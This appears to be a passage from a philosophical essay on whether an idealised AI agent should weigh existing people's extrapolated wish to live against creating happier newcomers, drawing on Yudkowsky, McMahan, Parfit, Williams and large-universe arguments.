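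Even if possible people are left out of the extrapolation, their well-being can still count, because the ten might care about future people, and extrapolation might make them care more. Yudkowsky similarly would not extrapolate what animals want, but he expects that a small group of people who strongly opposed cruelty could protect them, because few others would gain much from cruelty. Many possible people could likewise come to exist if enough living people wanted them to.

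His reasons for leaving out animals, the dead and intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe also suggest a case for leaving out possible people. One is that wrongly leaving them out would be easier to correct than wrongly including them. If possible people ought to have a say, living people who knew more and reasoned better should discover this and give them one. But if the programmers included possible people by mistake, those people's wishes might help to keep the mistake in place.

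Yudkowsky also fears that some beings would have extrapolated wishes that almost nobody would want to include. He imagines animals choosing a future in which they rule over other animals that suffer. The problem is worse for possible people, because some possible person would want almost any given thing. For every possible person who would be glad to live in one future, there are others who could exist only in a different one. Somebody would have to decide which possible people to consult, and that choice could determine the result.

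A further reason is political. Yudkowsky wants a procedure that people can agree on before they know what it will recommend, so that they have less reason to fight for control of the AI. Everyone now alive is an obvious group to choose, and it includes everyone who could object to being left out, since possible people can't object.

But excluding someone because she can't protest is uncomfortable, and Yudkowsky doesn't apply that reason consistently. He includes young children and members of isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. Ignoring powerless living people seems unfair to him, and he points out that they will be present in the future the AI creates. Someone born next year will be present in it too, so this argument also supports including future people who will exist whatever the AI does, though not people whose existence depends on its choice.

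Yudkowsky describes a case that shows how serious the exclusion could be, in which 90 per cent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would want the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them. The victims would have no say, because they would not yet exist when the AI consults people. The other 10 per cent might object, but the majority could want this power strongly enough to outvote them.

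He suggests checking the result against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the AI project. They could accept or reject the plan as a whole but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would consult everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated reasoning that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote on the new plan, and if they rejected that too, the AI would shut down. The artificial people would still have no say, so their safety would depend on whether the contributors cared about them.

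Leaving out the dead creates a problem for the ten as well. If the agent could kill them first and extrapolate people's wishes afterwards, their wish to live would no longer count, and nobody it consulted would need to object to the killing. The agent therefore has to fix the date at which it consults people and count the wishes of everyone alive then, including anyone its plan would kill.

The case for starting with living people is strong when the question is how to build an AI that people could accept, but it only weakly supports the claim that Keep is the better choice. Someone who thinks the newcomers' happiness matters as much as the ten's will object that the procedure leaves out the newcomers.

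### Mistakes about death

Epicurus thought that the fear of death comes from a mistake, because death can't harm a person while she is alive, and once she is dead she no longer exists to be harmed. His Roman follower Lucretius added that nobody minds the time before birth, when they did not exist either. If the ten want to live only because they believe being dead would be bad for them, a perfect understanding of death might remove the wish.

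In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, a 1992 conference paper, McMahan considers the argument that death eliminates a person's desires rather than frustrating them, and that a desire that no longer exists can't go unsatisfied. McMahan agrees that losing a conditional desire can be as good as satisfying it. A person with an itch doesn't care whether she scratches it or it goes away. But if a drug made a novelist stop wanting to finish her book, she would have lost something even though she no longer minded. McMahan thinks the loss is still bad when the desire ends because the novelist dies.

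An Epicurean can reply that the novelist still exists after taking the drug, so there is someone for the loss to be bad for. The usual answer is to compare whole lives, as Broome does when he measures the harm of dying. The shorter life is worse for her even if she doesn't suffer after her death.

Someone who agreed with Epicurus that being dead isn't unpleasant could lose her dread of death and still want to see her daughter grow up, because that desire doesn't depend on believing otherwise. Bernard Williams argued along these lines that wanting something gives a person a reason to resist whatever would stop her from getting it. Death would stop her from getting most of what she wants, so her categorical desires (those that don't depend on her already expecting to be alive) give her a reason to avoid it even if she has no false beliefs about it.

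Williams doubted that such desires could last for ever. He discussed a play in which an elixir has kept a woman called Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and indifferent and refuses to take any more. If Williams was right about her, a person who knew what an endless life would be like might not want one. But the ten want only a limited future, worth 50 units to each of them. The argument weakens their wish only if they would lose interest in life before that future ended.

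### What Parfit's view does to the wish

Derek Parfit's view of personal identity could weaken the wish in a different way. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that it matters less than people think whether a future person will be them. What matters is how far that person's memories, intentions and character are connected with theirs. Parfit wrote that believing this made his death seem less bad. It would break the most direct connections between his present experiences and future ones, but other people would still remember him, and his thoughts might influence theirs.

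As McMahan explains, Parfit also thought that if the boundaries between lives are less important, who has an experience should matter less morally, and the experience itself should matter more. That would make the newcomers' 60 units a better substitute for the ten's 50. An agent could then see Replace as more like moving a benefit from one part of a life to another.

McMahan tests the idea on an imaginary creature that has very pleasant experiences but can't remember anything from a few seconds ago and has no plans or lasting character. He thinks little would be lost if this creature died and another took its place, because its experiences hardly form a single life. The ten, by contrast, remember their pasts and have plans that will take years to carry out, so by Parfit's own standard their lives contain much of what matters in survival.

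Learning that Parfit was right might therefore change what the ten want without making them willing to die. One of them might stop caring whether a future person would strictly be her, and care instead that someone with her memories and plans carries on. The newcomers in Replace would not have her memories and plans. If they were copies of the ten, with the ten's memories, a well-informed person might object much less to Replace.

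### The wish as an evolved habit

Animals that tried hard to stay alive tended to leave more offspring, so evolution would have produced a strong attachment to life even in creatures whose lives were not worth living. Someone might conclude that the wish to live is only a habit, and that people would give it up if they understood where it came from.

The wish's evolutionary origin is a reason not to treat its strength as a measure of how good someone's life is, but it isn't enough to show that the wish is mistaken. Evolution also explains why people dislike pain and enjoy each other's company, and hardly anyone stops caring about these things on learning this. Yudkowsky makes the general point that everything people say they value has a physical explanation, and that having one doesn't make it less valuable.

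The argument would also weaken the case for Replace, because an agent that ignored every evolved desire would have to ignore much of what makes the newcomers' lives happy. The agent needs some way to tell which desires to discount, and the most natural test is whether the person would want to keep the desire once she understood it. Many people would gladly lose their terror of death, but far fewer would want to lose their attachment to their friends, their work and the years ahead, even if both have the same evolutionary origin.

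### McMahan's test of preference accounts

If the badness of death depended entirely on what the victim wanted, idealisation would matter a great deal, because changing the wish would change how bad the death was. McMahan tests such theories by looking at people and animals whose desires don't match what they would lose. On the simplest version, death is bad for someone only because it prevents her from satisfying her categorical desires. A baby has very few of these, and none while it sleeps. Its death might then be slightly bad for it when awake but not bad at all when asleep, which McMahan finds absurd.

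Adults who die also lose good things they don't yet want. A theory could try to include these by asking what a person would want if she knew about them. This would work for someone who has never heard of astronomy and would love it, but it works less well for people who agree to have a child only because their partner wants one. McMahan observes that some of them come to value being a parent more than anything they cared about before, yet no amount of thinking beforehand would have made them want it. If they die before the child is born, they lose something very valuable that they would not have wanted even if they had been well informed.

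A harder case is a teenager who despises what he will care about in middle age. He would rather die young, though not yet, than become that sort of person. Full information might not change his mind, because he already knows what he will become and hates it. McMahan thinks an early death would still deprive him of goods he would have been glad to have. An agent that honoured only his present informed wish would see no loss in his dying at thirty.

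McMahan therefore bases the badness of death mainly on the future goods a person misses, discounted as usual for weak psychological connections to her future self. Losing a good is worse if she already wanted it, and worse again if her death makes past efforts pointless, as when a student dies after years of training for a career. Finally, he adds the wish to go on living.

McMahan adds it because of a case in which two people want equally strongly to live. One has children to raise and a book to finish. The other is very old and ill, with little to look forward to, but is terrified of no longer existing. Death is clearly worse for the first. Yet McMahan thinks it would also be somewhat bad for the second, simply because that person wants to live, though he doubts that this could make the death very bad.

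The difference between these factors matters in the test cases. If the bare wish to live counted for only 5 units, subtracting it for ten people would leave Replace at 550, still ahead of Keep at 500. But the ten presumably want many of the goods they would lose. If wanting those goods made each person's loss of 50 units 30 per cent worse, that would add 15 units per person. Subtracting 20 units for each of them would lower Replace to 400 and Remove to 460, so Keep would win. Most of the protection, 15 of the 20 units, comes from what the ten want to do with their lives rather than from the wish to live as such.

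So idealisation threatens the ten less than it first seems to. Even if they learned that their bare wish to live came from terror or habit, and so lost it, that would remove only 5 of those 20 units, and Keep would still beat Replace by 50. They would become replaceable only if better information also made them stop caring about most of their plans and the people they love.

### Unhappy people who want to live

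Suppose the old man wants to go on living, but the rest of his life would contain −20 units of well-being. If his terror comes from imagining death as endless darkness, the agent could correct that mistake, and he might then be content to die. But he might understand everything perfectly and still want to live. An agent that weighs his informed wish against his well-being lets him live if the wish is worth 30 units. If it is worth only 10, the agent concludes that killing him would be better, for his own good and against his will. Most people would find this outrageous, and a constraint based on his autonomy would forbid it.

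The problem is larger if someone can create people who are miserable yet love life. The economist Robin Hanson expects that if human minds can be copied onto computers, competition will push the copies' wages very low, but they will still value being alive. In an online debate about this, some people took the wish to live as evidence that such lives would be worth living. A sceptic compared the copies to mice that seek brain stimulation even when it is painful. If a mind can want something that hurts it, its wish to live doesn't prove that its life is good.

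Employers would also be likely to copy the workers most willing to carry on, and copies that wanted to stop might not last long. The survivors' answers about whether they wanted to live would then reflect who had been copied more than whether the average life was good. Evolution gives humans a weaker version of this selection bias.

Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a stranger case, a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured. The desire doesn't come from pleasure and doesn't fade when the torture begins. The essay suggests thinking of a brain as an election in which many parts vote on what to do. If the parts that feel the pain voted against the torture, but a fault reversed their votes on the way to the parts that control behaviour, the agent should pay attention to the original votes.

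The same reasoning could lead an agent to overrule a copy that said it wanted to live, because the parts of its mind that suffer might have preferred to stop. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that outsiders may be worse than people themselves at judging what they want, and that power to overrule people for their own good invites abuse. It recommends that when most people say they are glad to be alive, we generally believe them. An idealised agent wouldn't make such errors, but it would still have to decide whether to give more weight to a person's considered answer or to the balance of her feelings.

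The agent could ask what a copy would want if it knew how its love of life had come about and could choose its own desires. Some copies might immediately give up the wish to go on existing, while others might identify with it completely, as many people do with their love for their children, even though they know it comes from evolution. For these other copies, the wish would survive idealisation, but this wouldn't show that their lives were good.

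Refusing to create such people is different from killing them. One participant in the same online debate didn't know whether 56 years of life had contained more good than bad, and saw no reason for anyone to create another person to live the same life. The participant still did not want to die, and was looking forward to a holiday. Someone can have a reason to continue a life that nobody had a reason to start, because she has since formed attachments. So an agent could refuse to create an unhappy copy and also refuse to delete one that wanted to live.

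Other people want to live mainly for somebody else's sake. They may believe that their lives contain more bad than good but stay alive because their work helps others. Full information might strengthen this wish by showing them how much good they do. The agent would be wrong to treat the wish as evidence of their well-being, or to ignore it because their well-being is low.

### The argument from a very large universe

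An idealised agent would also know how big the universe is. If it is infinite, or if every quantum event produces many branches, almost everyone who could exist may exist somewhere. One estimate puts the nearest exact duplicate of any given person no more than about 10^(10^29) metres away. In such a universe, someone the agent decides not to create here will still live elsewhere, so the agent can concentrate on making life better for the people who already exist here.

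This argument supports near-indifference to adding people without claiming that a happy life has no value. But it seems to apply equally to death. If copies of the ten will live on elsewhere, killing the ten here won't remove them from the universe either. An agent that doesn't mind leaving the newcomers uncreated, because they exist somewhere, has the same reason not to mind killing the ten.

Supporters of the argument answer that killing someone doesn't undo her birth. It shortens the life of one of her copies, and so lowers the average length of her copies' lives. On this view, the agent should care how well each person's life goes on average across all the places where she lives, not merely whether she exists at least once.

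Suppose each of the ten has a million copies, who would each have 90 units over their lives. Killing one of the ten here would deprive her of 50 units, which lowers her copies' average by 50 millionths of a unit. Suppose also that each newcomer already has a million copies elsewhere, who average 50 units. Creating another with 60 units raises that average by about 10 millionths. Keep is therefore better, even though each newcomer would have 60 units and each of the ten would lose only 50. Replace would be better only if the newcomers' copies elsewhere averaged less than 10 units.

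So the argument can distinguish killing from not creating, but only by averaging over each person's copies. The agent is then no longer indifferent to adding people, because it has a reason to create someone if her life here would be better than her copies' average, and a reason not to if it would be worse. If her copies elsewhere lived in misery, the agent might have a strong reason to create her here, even if that made existing people somewhat worse off.

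The differences also shrink as the number of copies grows, and with infinitely many copies, one death may not change the average at all. Killing the ten would then matter no more than leaving the newcomers uncreated. The agent might avoid this result by recognising that its exact copies in the same situation will make the same choice. If one in every hundred copies of each of the ten faces such an agent, choosing Replace lowers each person's average by half a unit, however many copies there are. This helps only if proportions of an infinite number of people are meaningful, which is controversial.

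It is also unclear why distant copies should matter to someone who wants to live. A woman who wants to see her daughter grow up doesn't get her wish if a copy of her, too far away to send a message, watches a copy of her daughter grow up. But if a distant copy can't satisfy her wish, it is hard to see how one could give a newcomer the life that newcomer would otherwise miss. A defender could reply that a newcomer who doesn't exist here has no daughter and no wishes here, so a life elsewhere is just as good for her. That reply relies on the difference between people who exist and people who might exist, which an agent could accept in a universe of any size.
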